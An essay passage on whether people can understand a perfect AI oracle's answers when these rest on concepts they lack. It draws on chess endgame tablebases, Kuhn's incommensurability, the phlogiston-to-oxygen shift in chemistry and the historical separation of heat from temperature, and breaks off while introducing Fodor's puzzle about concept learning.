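# Can people understand answers that rest on concepts they do not have?

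## The worry: a true answer that nobody can understand

In discussions of artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in the book *Superintelligence*, and AI safety researchers took it up. Even if an oracle were always right, including on questions that no person can settle, the people who consult it might be no wiser. If the true answer depends on concepts that nobody has yet formed, people can write it down, and perhaps act on it, without understanding it.

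Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine a scientific oracle that is never wrong about how a particle physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will produce or what a given protein does. The oracle would transform technology, but they argue that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

In 2023 Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, asked what would stand between a perfect oracle and human knowledge. Their project was DebateGPT, a language model that they trained to argue with itself, on the theory that a position which survives every possible challenge is true. In the closing chapter they set aside the real model's weaknesses and grant it flawless engineering and unlimited time and computing power. Its users could still fail to know anything new. To know something,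 on the usual account, a person has to believe it, it has to be true, and the person's justification has to connect properly to its truth. (A glance at a stopped clock, at the one moment when it happens to be right, gives a true belief by luck.)

The paper describes three obstacles. First, people may ask a badly formed question that has no single true answer, such as the height difference between the tallest short man and the shortest tall man. Second, they may get a true answer that they cannot understand. Third, they may have no grounds for trusting the answer. A perfect record on questions that people can check is not enough, because a machine that is truthful only on those questions would have the same record. Inspecting the design would help if people understood it, but machine learning regularly yields methods that their designers do not understand. The best hope the paper offers for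 trust is an algorithm simple enough for its users to understand fully.

Bricman and colleagues write that users who don't understand an answer end up "merely parroting true answers". They say the answer may be too complex to follow, or it may involve concepts that are incommensurable with the ones people have now. They propose having the machine lead the learner back through its own debates, a remedy aimed mostly at missing concepts. Answers that are merely too complex pose a different problem, and chess has the clearest examples.

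### Perfect moves without a short reason

An endgame tablebase is a database of every chess position with a given small set of pieces, along with each position's result under perfect play. A player who enters one of these positions gets back the best move.

Programmers build a tablebase backwards from checkmate. Let W(0) be the set of positions in which Black is checkmated. A position with Black to move goes into W(n) if it is in no earlier set, Black has at least one legal move, and after every such move White has a reply that leads to a position in an earlier set. The computer fills W(1), then W(2), and so on until it finds no new positions. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the smaller tables first.

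There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal chess positions with seven pieces and almost a hundred times as many with eight. In *Op1*, Lichess announced a partial eight-piece table in 2025. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of eight-piece positions, though about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The site's developers do not expect the complete set any time soon.

The longest forced wins grow too. With four pieces, a queen can need a little over 30 moves to beat a rook. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives records of 115 moves for five pieces, 262 for six and 549 for seven. Many people expected eight pieces to bring wins of more than a thousand moves, but in the endings without pawns the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found a maximum of 584. (Some of these counts run to checkmate and some stop at the capture or promotion that decides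 the game.)

The moves in a 549-move chess win, such as knight jumps, king steps and checks, are all familiar to a beginner. But no player can get a reason for them that is short enough to grasp. The complete explanation for White's 200th move is that White has an answer to every Black reply, then an answer to every reply after that, and so on for about 350 more moves. Nobody can hold all of that in mind. Strong players who work through such lines often cannot tell whether White has made any progress in the last hundred moves.

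Even much shorter endings can be hard to understand. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one move that saved the draw, a bishop retreat to the corner. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. Anyone can now confirm it with one lookup in the table, but the result doesn't include a reason.

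Some simple chess endings have a short explanation. A king and rook beat a lone king by confining it to a smaller and smaller part of the board, and a child can learn that in an afternoon. Nothing guarantees a similar explanation for the 549-move win, which depends on the whole tree of continuations. A tree that size may have no pattern that compresses it, but it may also have one that people have missed. Beginners have to calculate simple pawn endings move by move until they learn about "the opposition", a standoff between two kings in which whoever has to move gives way. After that, they can judge many of the same endings at a glance. So an answer that looks hopelessly long might have a short explanation that uses a concept people don't yet have.

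### No common measure

A missing concept can also make a very short answer, such as "Planets orbit the sun", impossible to understand. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet was something that went round the earth, and the sun was one of the planets. An astronomer who knew only that system could parse every word and still find the sentence incoherent, even with more time or a better memory.

A concept here is a unit of thought, such as "temperature" or "prime number", that people use to group things and draw inferences about them. Ptolemy's concept of "planet" included both the sun and Mars, and people who used it could infer that both circle the earth. The Copernican concept included the earth and Mars but not the sun. Both theories used the same word, which made the difference harder to spot.

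The term for this kind of mismatch, "incommensurable", comes from Greek geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however small, fits into each of them a whole number of times. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because they have no such unit. Suppose one fitted n times into the side and m times into the diagonal. Pythagoras' theorem would then give m² = 2n², so m would have to be even. Writing m = 2k gives n² = 2k², so n would have to be even too. The same argument would then apply to the halved numbers, and to each later pair of halves, but positive whole numbers cannot be halved forever without leaving a fraction. Anyone can still compare the two lengths to as many decimal places as they need. The diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side.

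The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck was already using the word "incommensurable" for styles of scientific thinking in the 1920s, but it became famous, and controversial, in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each popularised it that year as a description of successive scientific theories, though they meant somewhat different things by it. Feyerabend meant a logical relation. Words such as "mass" and "length" change their meaning between Newton and Einstein, so neither theory's statements follow from the other's or formally contradict them. Kuhn at first used the word broadly, for changes in problems, standards and concepts together, but later narrowed it to the way a theory sorts things into kinds. Within one theory, two kinds may not overlap unless one contains the other, so a dog can also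 be a mammal but cannot also be a cat. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets do overlap, since Mars belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. A follower of Ptolemy therefore could not just add the new concept of a planet to the existing ones, but had to give up the old concept or at least keep it separate.

Many readers thought Kuhn was calling science irrational. He spent decades replying that incommensurable theories can still be compared. They can also be learned, as he knew from experience. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he found passages of Aristotle's physics absurd, but they made sense once he saw that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. In his later work, Kuhn insisted that a historian who does this is learning a language and becomes bilingual, with two sets of concepts to keep apart.

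Two sets of concepts are incommensurable when some statements in one cannot be translated into the other without loss. If an oracle's concepts and its users' concepts are incommensurable, complete translation is impossible, because not all of the oracle's answers can be restated in words and concepts the users already have. The users may still be able to understand those answers through concept learning, in which they acquire the concepts they lacked. Whether there are concepts that humans can never learn is a separate dispute.

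### Repeating, checking, using, explaining

"Understand" can mean several things. Someone who can only repeat an answer can state it correctly but do nothing else with it. Checking an answer means confirming it without relying on trust in whoever gave it. Using it means applying it, including in situations the answer did not spell out. Explaining it means saying why it is true.

People can work out what a design will do without understanding why it works. Physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues worked on an AI system that designs gravitational-wave detectors, extremely sensitive instruments that hundreds of researchers had been improving for twenty to thirty years. The system found more than a dozen designs that are better, at least in theory. Anyone with the right training can calculate what these designs will do, by hand or with independent software. Yet Krenn and Champion report that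 after half a year of analysis, the team could not say why the designs work. Krenn's group had earlier used a program to discover a new way of entangling photons, and in that case the physicists worked out the principle. Such analyses usually take them weeks.

Krenn and Champion borrow a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's group could only do the calculations for the detectors, but it passed something like this test with Theseus, a later program that draws its quantum-optics solutions as simplified graphs. The researchers saw at once what made one solution work for qubits, the two-level units of quantum computing, and extended it to systems with more levels.

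Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes pragmatic understanding, which concerns what a person can do, from explanatory understanding and from "objectual" understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. Stuart argues that pragmatic understanding takes more than ability. It takes skill, which a person has learned and can direct. Anyone with working eyes can look at an X-ray, but a radiologist has trained to search it for tumours and could teach someone else to do the same. By this standard, a player who wins by copying moves from a tablebase has repeated the answer without pragmatically understanding it.

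How much a person needs to understand depends on what they have to do with the answer. A patient needs a drug that works and good reason to think that somebody competent has checked it. A regulator has to be able to do the checking. An engineer needs to use a result under conditions that the original answer never mentioned, and a research scientist generally wants the explanation because it suggests what to try next. The hard case is someone who must decide whether to follow an oracle's advice when no trial run is possible. A good explanation may then be the only way to check the advice, and if so, the person can't judge whether to trust the advice without understanding the explanation.

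### Concepts that arrive too fast

The computational biologist Carter gives the worry a more urgent form in *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press. Chess players now defer to engines whose moves make no sense to them, and Carter asks what happens if scientists come to treat AI systems the same way. The rules of chess are fixed, but a powerful scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. Those changes took generations. Carter thinks AI systems could make such changes in years or months, especially once they form their own research communities, and that discoveries may end up in a mass of output that no human institution can interpret.

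Carter's timescale is a forecast without a measured case to support it. The comparison with generations also needs care, because whole professions took that long to give up their old concepts while the evidence was still coming in and careers depended on the outcome. A student today learns the basics of germ theory in a few lessons. Carter's scenario depends on how quickly new concepts arrive compared with how quickly specialists can learn them. If a field overturned its concepts every three months, specialists who needed a year to absorb each change would fall behind for good, even with excellent teachers, while those who needed three weeks would keep up. Nobody has good figures on this for concepts that machines invent.

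Carter also writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", which seems too strong. The essay's own example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some seventy years although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials. That is true, but the trials served to check the drug, and a drug proposed by an oracle could go through trials too. Doctors could then prescribe it without knowing its mechanism, though researchers would lack an explanation to guide their search for the next drug.

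Carter wants a "translation layer" between human and AI science to keep discoveries usable. Translation in the strict sense would be enough for people who already have the concepts, but people who lack them would need something closer to the "Teacher AI" that Krenn and Champion propose, which would set exercises and track whether its students can do them.

Long before machines, people were many times given answers that rested on unfamiliar concepts. We can compare these cases by asking the same questions about each. Did people lack a concept, or just the time and memory to follow a long argument? What, if anything, helped them understand? How did anyone test their understanding, given that people can repeat an answer fluently without understanding it? How many hours of work did it take, and which old ideas did people have to give up?

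## Atoms and phlogiston: understanding across a change of concepts in chemistry

The Greek word *atomos* means "uncuttable", yet physicists speak of splitting atoms. Bricman and colleagues treat the phrase as a trace of a past upheaval in concepts, the kind that a machine's answers might cause again.

The English chemist John Dalton made atoms the basis of chemistry in the early nineteenth century. He held that an atom was the smallest part of an element, that all atoms of one element weighed the same, and that nothing could divide them. He used these assumptions to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight.

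J. J. Thomson undermined the claim that atoms cannot be divided in 1897. He measured the particles in cathode rays, which stream from the negative terminal of an almost empty glass tube, and found that their ratio of mass to charge was about a thousandth of that of a charged hydrogen atom. The ratio was roughly the same whichever gas and metal he used, so he concluded that atoms of every kind contain these particles, which physicists now call electrons. A few years later Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that thorium turns into other elements as it gives off radiation. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton broke up lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann detected barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken roughly in half.

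Much of Dalton's concept survived. An atom is still the smallest portion of an element, and no chemical reaction changes its nucleus. But atoms of the same element can differ in weight, and we now call them "uncuttable" only in the sense that chemical methods cannot split them.

A follower of Dalton might have called a divisible atom a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but we could explain it in words he already knew by saying that the smallest portion of gold has parts, and that those parts are not gold. Dalton used "atom" to mean both the smallest portion of an element and something that cannot be divided, and physicists found that the smallest portion of an element can be divided. Learning what electrons and nuclei do would take the follower much more work, but he could understand the bare claim that atoms can be split well enough. Eighteenth-century chemistry has a harder example,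 in which several concepts changed together.

### Burning as a loss

Joseph Priestley, an English minister and chemist, thought that things burn because they contain phlogiston, and that burning is the escape of phlogiston into the air. Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that phlogiston was a "principle" in an old sense of the word, meaning an ingredient that gives a body some property, in this case the ability to burn.

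Metals contained phlogiston too. A metal that lost its phlogiston on heating crumbled into a "calx", a powder that modern chemists call an oxide. A metal was therefore a compound of calx and phlogiston, and the calx was simpler than the metal. To turn a calx back into metal, a chemist heated it with charcoal, which burns away almost completely and so had to be rich in phlogiston. Air could absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston, which was why a candle in a closed jar went out.

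This was a good theory. It treated burning and rusting as the same kind of process. It also held that metals are all shiny and easy to bend because they all contain phlogiston, while their calxes, which have lost it, look like many different kinds of earth. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they lost this explanation of why metals are alike and had no replacement for about a century.

In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight through a lens onto red calx of mercury. The calx turned into liquid mercury and gave off a gas, which he called an air. Candles flared in the new air, and mice stayed conscious longer in it than in common air, according to the lecture notes *Chemical Revolution*. Priestley believed that metals contain phlogiston and calxes don't, so he reasoned that the mercury must have taken in phlogiston as it formed, and that the new air was air that had lost its phlogiston. It would therefore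 have plenty of room for the phlogiston coming off a candle, which explained the bright flame. He named it "dephlogisticated air".

Antoine Lavoisier, who learned from Priestley how to make the gas, reversed the account. In his theory, a burning body takes in oxygen from the air. Metals are elements, and a calx is a compound of a metal with oxygen. The red calx gives off oxygen because it already contained oxygen. Common air is a mixture of gases, and the candle in the jar goes out when the oxygen runs low.

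Lavoisier's theory also differs from modern chemistry. He thought that oxygen gas was oxygen combined with "caloric", a material substance of heat, and that burning released the caloric. In phlogiston theory, the substance released came from the fuel rather than the gas. Lavoisier named oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former" because he believed that all acids contain it. Hydrochloric acid contains none, as Humphry Davy concluded around 1810, so the literal meaning of "oxygen" is wrong, like that of "atom".

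### Putting Priestley into modern words

Some sentences from phlogiston chemistry translate easily into modern terms. A chemist today would write "Red calx of mercury, heated with a burning lens, turns into mercury and gives off an air" as 2HgO → 2Hg + O₂. The equation shows the calx as a compound, which Priestley would have denied, but a reader who wants to repeat the experiment loses nothing. "A mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air" is just as easy to translate. Replacing "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" gives a true sentence that anyone can test.

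The same substitution turns "Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston" into "Oxygen is air that has lost its phlogiston", which is false on any modern account. The original sentence uses "dephlogisticated air" as a description, and nothing fits that description.

"Lead calx takes in phlogiston and becomes lead" is harder to translate. In the early 1780s Priestley heated lead calx in "inflammable air", which modern chemists call hydrogen. The gas disappeared as the lead appeared, and he concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston. Translating "phlogiston" as "hydrogen", as his report might suggest, does not make the sentence true. When a smelter heats the calx with charcoal, carbon carries the oxygen away, and no hydrogen need be present. Even in Priestley's vessel, the lead took nothing in. The hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to make water, which was easy to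 miss because he had trapped the gas over water.

"Phlogiston is the principle of inflammability" has no modern equivalent. Chemists no longer believe that all fuels share an ingredient, and they no longer explain properties by principles in the old sense. Replacing "phlogiston" with "electrons" doesn't work either, even though a metal gives up electrons when it becomes a calx and regains them when it turns back into metal. A calx still contains many electrons, whereas it was supposed to have lost its phlogiston. Phlogiston was also supposed to put out a candle by filling the air around it, which electrons don't do.

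### One word, two references

In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this uneven result into a method of translation. He argued that what a scientific term refers to can change from one use to the next, depending on how the speaker fixes the reference. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he used "dephlogisticated air" for the gas in a jar in front of him, but to nothing when he used it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. A modern reader can translate Priestley one use at a time, writing "oxygen" for the first kind of use and the full description for the second.

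Kitcher's method has the advantage of explaining how Priestley could make discoveries with a vocabulary built on a mistake, and how Lavoisier could learn from him. If "dephlogisticated air" had never referred to anything, the reports about mice and candles would not have described any real gas.

Sankey objects that this is not translation. A French translator does have to render the English word "bank" as *rive* in one place and *banque* in another, but "bank" really has two unconnected meanings. Priestley had one meaning in mind throughout. He thought that the gas in the jar was the very substance that the theory described, and that was his discovery as he saw it. A translator who uses two expressions has removed the claim that they name the same thing. Sankey therefore sets a stricter test: a term translates into a theory only if some expression of that theory can have its reference fixed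 in all the same ways. "Dephlogisticated air" fails. Even pointing at the jar is not quite the same act for the two men, since Priestley meant "this kind of air" and Lavoisier "this gas". (Historians disagree about how far Priestley still thought of the airs as varieties of one substance, so the argument from pointing is the shakier half.)

It is also hard in practice to sort uses of a term by what fixed their reference. When Priestley wrote that he had breathed dephlogisticated air, he had both a particular sample and the theory in mind, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which of them determined what the term referred to.

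The two sides want different things from a translation. Kitcher's method lets a reader work out which of Priestley's reports were true, and get nearly all of them right, but it doesn't explain why Priestley expected the candle to flare. He expected it because he thought air without phlogiston had room for more of it. In Kitcher's translation, this argument starts with a real gas and reaches a true conclusion, but the step between them relies on phlogiston, which doesn't exist, so the conclusion has no support.

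### Learning the old chemistry

Kindi (2019) recalls in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* that until the 1960s philosophers generally assumed that scientific texts, unlike poems, posed no problem for translators. Kuhn (1983) restated the case against this assumption in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, partly in reply to Kitcher. He agreed that a modern chemist can often say what Priestley was referring to, but denied that this amounts to translating Priestley.

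Kuhn's reason was that a few of the old terms depend on each other, so a reader has to learn the whole group before using any one of them. To explain "phlogiston", a chemist of the time would have used "principle" and "element", whose meanings had also changed by the twentieth century. Historians who learn these terms together have learned the language of a text that was partly unintelligible to them, but in Kuhn's view they may still be unable to translate it into their own.

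Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, gives an example from much later physics. Before 1907 Max Planck wrote about an "energy element", which modern readers naturally take to be the quantum, an indivisible packet of energy. Planck meant one of the parts into which he had mentally divided a range of energies, and a body could have any energy in that range. Readers who assume the modern meaning find passages that make no sense, and they tend to blame Planck. Kuhn still claims in the same paper that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything a speaker of another can say.

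Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn gradually narrowed his claim about how much of scientific language changes in a revolution. In 1962 Kuhn wrote as though scientists on either side of a revolution lived in different worlds. By 1983 he was claiming only "local" incommensurability, confined to a small group of terms that define one another, while most of the shared vocabulary kept its meaning. Paul Feyerabend continued to hold that the change affects all of a theory's terms, including those scientists use to report observations.

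The phlogiston case fits Kuhn's local version better. "Mouse", "candle", "mercury" and "ounce" meant much the same to both sides, and so did the reading on a balance. A hundred grams of mercury makes about 108 grams of calx, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the metal has only lost something. Defenders of phlogiston saw this, and some answered that the metal takes up water or another heavier substance as its phlogiston leaves. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that the two theories at first fitted the evidence about equally well, and bases his case against phlogiston on results from the 1780s, especially weights. If Feyerabend were right about the observation terms, it would be hard to see why the weights were a problem for anyone.

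Kuhn's later account, in which the kinds of rival theories clash, fits this case too. Both chemistries divided substances into simple and compound, but Priestley took lead to be compound and its calx simple, while Lavoisier held the reverse. As with Ptolemy's planets, nobody can add the new kind to the old list, since lead would then be both simple and compound. The same difficulty arises in translating everyday English into French. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, borrows the sentence "the cat sat on the mat" from the linguist John Lyons. A French speaker can choose the right word in any particular case, whether *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, but no single French sentence covers exactly the same situations as the English one, because the two languages divide up floor coverings differently.

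English people still learn to buy rugs in Paris, but like Kuhn's bilingual historian, they have to remember which language they are using. A historian who knows both chemistries but forgets which one is in use will call lead an element in an argument that depends on lead being a compound.

### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of rival sets of concepts was incoherent. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) argues against the picture that separates raw experience from the various conceptual schemes that organise it.

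Davidson ties conceptual schemes to languages. If two languages translate into each other, their speakers share a scheme, so a truly different scheme needs a language that does not translate into ours. But to treat a noise as an assertion, a listener has to work out what the speaker believes and what the words mean at the same time. The only way to do this is to assume that the speaker is right about most plain matters. On that assumption, a word people shout whenever it starts to rain probably has to do with rain. A listener who succeeds at this has begun to translate, so if not one sentence can be translated, nothing shows that the noises are a language.

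Davidson thinks that we can't make sense of foreign speech being true if we have no way to translate it. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. We can explain that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white, but that explanation contains a translation, and without one Davidson thinks we don't know what "true in their language" would mean. He also objects to the talk of "organising". To organise a wardrobe is to arrange the separate things in it, and if foreigners are arranging the same shirts and shoes as we are, we can find words for those things.

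Davidson's argument is milder for cases where translation fails only in places. A listener can notice a local failure only because the rest of the conversation goes well. The listener can then say either that the other person has a different concept or that they have a different opinion, and nothing forces the listener to pick one over the other. Priestley, for example, could have had a strange concept of air or a false belief about oxygen.

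Davidson also teased Kuhn, calling him "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution" but pointing out that he used modern words to do it. Hilary Putnam made the complaint more harshly, writing that it was "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, replies that Kuhn claimed only that the vocabulary of modern chemistry, a small part of English, lacks the means to describe phlogiston, not that English as a whole does. One can use the whole language to explain why a word from one specialised vocabulary has no equivalent in another.

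The objection also assumes that people understand a foreign expression by translating it. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, distinguishes translation, a relation between two languages that depends on what each can express, from understanding, a relation between a person and a language. Bilingual speakers don't translate every sentence before they grasp it. Children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into, so understanding can't always require translation.

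The philosopher Peter Achinstein had doubted that learning a theory is much like a child's learning a first language. Somebody explains the new terms to students in words they already know, so the students don't have to work out the meanings by watching chemists. Sankey accepts this point and uses it to support his own argument. Since the rival theories share most of a language, the learner has far less to do than a child. He also concedes that anyone may add "phlogiston" to English with its old meaning, and that a sentence containing the word then "translates" into the enlarged English. But this success is trivial, since the reader still has to learn the added word.

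So does phlogiston have a translation or not? "An ingredient that makes things burn and leaves them as they burn" is plain English, and it gives a newcomer a fair idea. To that extent Davidson and Putnam are right that the gap is easy to exaggerate. But the definition alone won't tell anyone why charcoal counts as rich in phlogiston, or what Priestley would expect if he put a fresh candle into a jar where another had just gone out. For that a reader needs "principle", "calx" and "air" as well, along with some worked cases. (How learners put such a group of concepts together is a subject for psychology, and it has experiments of its own.)

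None of this refutes Davidson's stronger argument, which concerns a language that cannot be translated at all, because Priestley's English was not such a language. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes that argument, building counterexamples from Davidson's own work and arguing that he equivocates. Even if the argument is sound, it gives only limited reassurance to people who consult an oracle. If they can ask it questions in English and check many of its replies, they share a great deal of language with it, but they could still meet an answer about one subject in which six or seven crucial terms have no equivalents.

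### Priestley never gave in

Priestley defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, publishing *The Doctrine of Phlogiston Established* in 1800, but his experiments suggest that he understood the new chemistry. On Lavoisier's theory, inflammable air was hydrogen, and it came from water. Priestley heated well-dried charcoal with iron scale, an oxide of iron, and got plenty of inflammable gas although no water should have been there to supply it. He had worked out a consequence of a theory he rejected and found that the consequence seemed to be false. His objection was a good one until William Cruickshank showed in 1801 that the gas was carbon monoxide, not hydrogen.

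Someone who can only repeat a theory could not have thought of that test. Priestley did not believe Lavoisier's theory, but he knew what its concepts implied in a situation Lavoisier had not described, which is about as much as anyone could ask of a student.

Supporters and opponents of phlogiston understood each other. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated it into French the next year, and her husband and his allies added replies to the chapters. She had no difficulty with the word "phlogiston", because French chemists had used it for decades. Kirwan read the replies and gave up the phlogiston theory in 1791.

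Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* that Kuhn openly acknowledged that sceptics of a new theory may never accept it. Kuhn thought scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so two competent people can look at the same evidence and disagree without either being irrational. A chemist who cared most about the weights of substances had good reason to side with Lavoisier early, while one who wanted to know why metals are alike had some reason to wait.

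So whether a user accepts an oracle's answer is poor evidence of whether they understood it. To find out, somebody has to ask the user what the answer implies about a new case. Kirwan and Priestley both had a working knowledge of Lavoisier's theory well before the argument was over, though nobody recorded how long it took them to learn it.

### Pointing at the same jar

A machine's answer might sound like nonsense, as "metals are elements" might have sounded to a chemist in 1770. The phlogiston case gives users some reason to keep trying to understand it, since the obstacle may be only a few words that have to be learned together. The case also suggests that a partial translation could let users follow the machine's instructions and check its predictions, as anyone can with Priestley's recipe for the new air, even if they completely misunderstand the machine's reasons.

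How far this carries over is uncertain. Human beings came up with the concepts of both phlogiston and oxygen, so clearly people could hold either one. The same is true of every change of concepts in the history of science. A concept that no person could acquire would have left no trace in that history, so past successes can't show that no such concepts exist.

Priestley and Lavoisier also had the same senses and much the same equipment. When they didn't understand each other's terms, they could follow a recipe for making a gas, collect it in a jar and weigh it, so each could be sure that the other was dealing with the same gas. A machine might group cases by a pattern across thousands of measurements that no person can recognize. Its users could not settle what a word referred to by looking at a sample, and would have to rely on the machine to identify which cases belonged to the group. But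 they could get more examples from the machine and try to predict its next answer, whereas a historian puzzled by Priestley's writing has only the examples he recorded.

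## Heat and temperature: how learners acquire a concept they could not state

Someone who needs a concept that nobody has formed yet can't say what is missing, and can't learn it from people who already have it, the way a historian can learn about phlogiston by reading those who used the concept. Psychologists have studied how people get past this point, mostly in children but also in a group of seventeenth-century scientists who had a single concept for what physicists now separate into heat and temperature.

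The Accademia del Cimento, which met in Florence from 1657 to 1667, was the first group to study heat systematically. Its members called themselves the Experimenters. They had good thermometers made of alcohol sealed in glass tubes. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, their usual weather thermometer read 13.5 degrees in melting ice, and they set the top of its scale by how far the alcohol rose in the summer sun.

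In a 1983 paper, Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey found that the Experimenters used a single quantity, "degree of heat", where we use two. Temperature is how hot something is, while the amount of heat is how much it takes to make it that hot. A lukewarm bath has a lower temperature than a cup of boiling tea, but it takes far more heat to warm the bath from cold. The Experimenters' degree of heat was both how hot a thing felt and how strong an effect it had, such as how much ice it could melt.

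The experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento thought of fire as a source of heat and ice as a source of cold, each acting on whatever was nearby. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes how they tested whether a mirror would reflect the cold of ice onto a thermometer, as it reflects the heat of glowing embers. To judge a source's strength, they often noted how fast or how far the alcohol in the thermometer moved, but rarely where it came to rest.

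The Experimenters' reports would look much the same if they had both concepts but wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise and fall together, and so used one as a stand-in for the other. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, says that the only way to tell is to look at the role the concept played in their theory. The Experimenters never measured heat and temperature separately, and never asked how the two were related. They connected a single thermal quantity, which no later theory uses, to mechanical effects. A modern reader has to take it as temperature in some passages and as amount of heat in others.

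This account may oversimplify by treating the academy as having one theory. Boschiero's *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento* uses unpublished letters to argue that the members designed their experiments on heat and cold to support their own philosophical positions. Still, people who disagree about what heat is can all fail to distinguish it from temperature.

### Thirty missing degrees

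If we mix 1 kilogram of water at 80°C with 3 kilograms at 20°C, and no heat escapes, the mixture settles at 35°C. Anyone who measures heat in degrees can't account for this, because the hot water has lost 45 degrees and the cold water has gained only 15. Averaging the two starting temperatures doesn't work either, since that gives 50°C.

Treating heat and temperature as two separate quantities gives the right answer. Let one unit be the amount of heat that warms 1 kilogram of water by one degree. The hot water loses 1 × (80 − T) units as it cools to the final temperature T, and the cold water gains 3 × (T − 20). These amounts must be equal, so 80 − T = 3T − 60, and T = 35. The hot water has therefore transferred 45 units of heat to the cold water.

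Physicists call the amount of heat an extensive quantity, which means that it adds up: two identical cups of hot water hold twice as much as one. Temperature is intensive. If both cups are at 80 degrees, pouring them together gives water at 80 degrees, not 160. (Physicists today reserve the word "heat" for energy on its way from one body to another, but the sums are the same.)

The AI pioneer John McCarthy found the Experimenters' confusion hard to believe. In a letter to Carey, McCarthy (1983) wrote that anyone who mixes unequal amounts of hot and cold water needs both heat and temperature to make sense of the result. Everyday experience teaches that a splash of cold water barely cools a full pot. He asked, "How then did they manage to remain confused?" The likely answer is that they rarely asked what temperature a mixture would reach. They wanted to know how strongly a source acts, and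 one quantity worked well enough for that. McCarthy thought that nearly all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some degree, so an intelligent program would have to use confused concepts and revise them when the confusion is discovered.

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature about a century after the Experimenters. In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, he complained that his predecessors had confused the quantity of heat in a body with its "strength or intensity". The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave, for example, knew that a thermometer gives the same reading for everything that has stood long enough in one room. He inferred that equal volumes of gold, air and feathers in that room must contain equal quantities of heat.

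Boerhaave himself had published the experiment that refuted this. At his request, Daniel Fahrenheit had mixed mercury and water at different temperatures. Black explained the result with round numbers. If we mix water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of water at 150, we get 125. If we replace the warmer water with mercury at the same temperature, we get only 120. The mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by only 20, although the water gains all the heat that the mercury loses. Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, so if heat were shared in proportion to weight, as many people supposed, the mixture should have reached about 146. Black concluded in 1760 that each substance has its own capacity for heat, which we can find only by experiment.

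Melting ice was an even clearer case. Most people thought that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to become water. Black pointed out that if this were true, the first warm day would melt a winter's snow within minutes and cause severe floods, whereas real snow takes weeks to melt. Heat must be flowing into the snow all that time, yet a thermometer reads the same in the meltwater as in the ice. He put ice into an equal weight of water at 80°C (176°F) and ended up with water at about its freezing point. If he had used ice-cold water instead of ice, the mixture would have been at 40°C. The missing heat had gone into melting the ice, and he called it "latent" because a thermometer doesn't show it.

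Black wrongly thought that heat was a kind of matter, but his distinction still holds. He could explain it in words his students already knew, as the difference between how much heat there is and how intense it is. Translating it into familiar words was not enough, because Boerhaave knew the words "quantity" and "intensity" and still took equal thermometer readings to mean equal quantities of heat. Black's students also had to learn which of the two a thermometer measures and how to work out the other.

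### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that, strictly speaking, nobody learns a new concept, which makes it hard to see how anyone could go from one concept to two. Suppose a child learns what "temperature" means by making guesses and checking them against examples. The child must eventually guess that temperature is such-and-such, where "such-and-such" picks out temperature. But making that guess requires already having a way of thinking about temperature, so a child who lacks one can't come up with the guess or test it.

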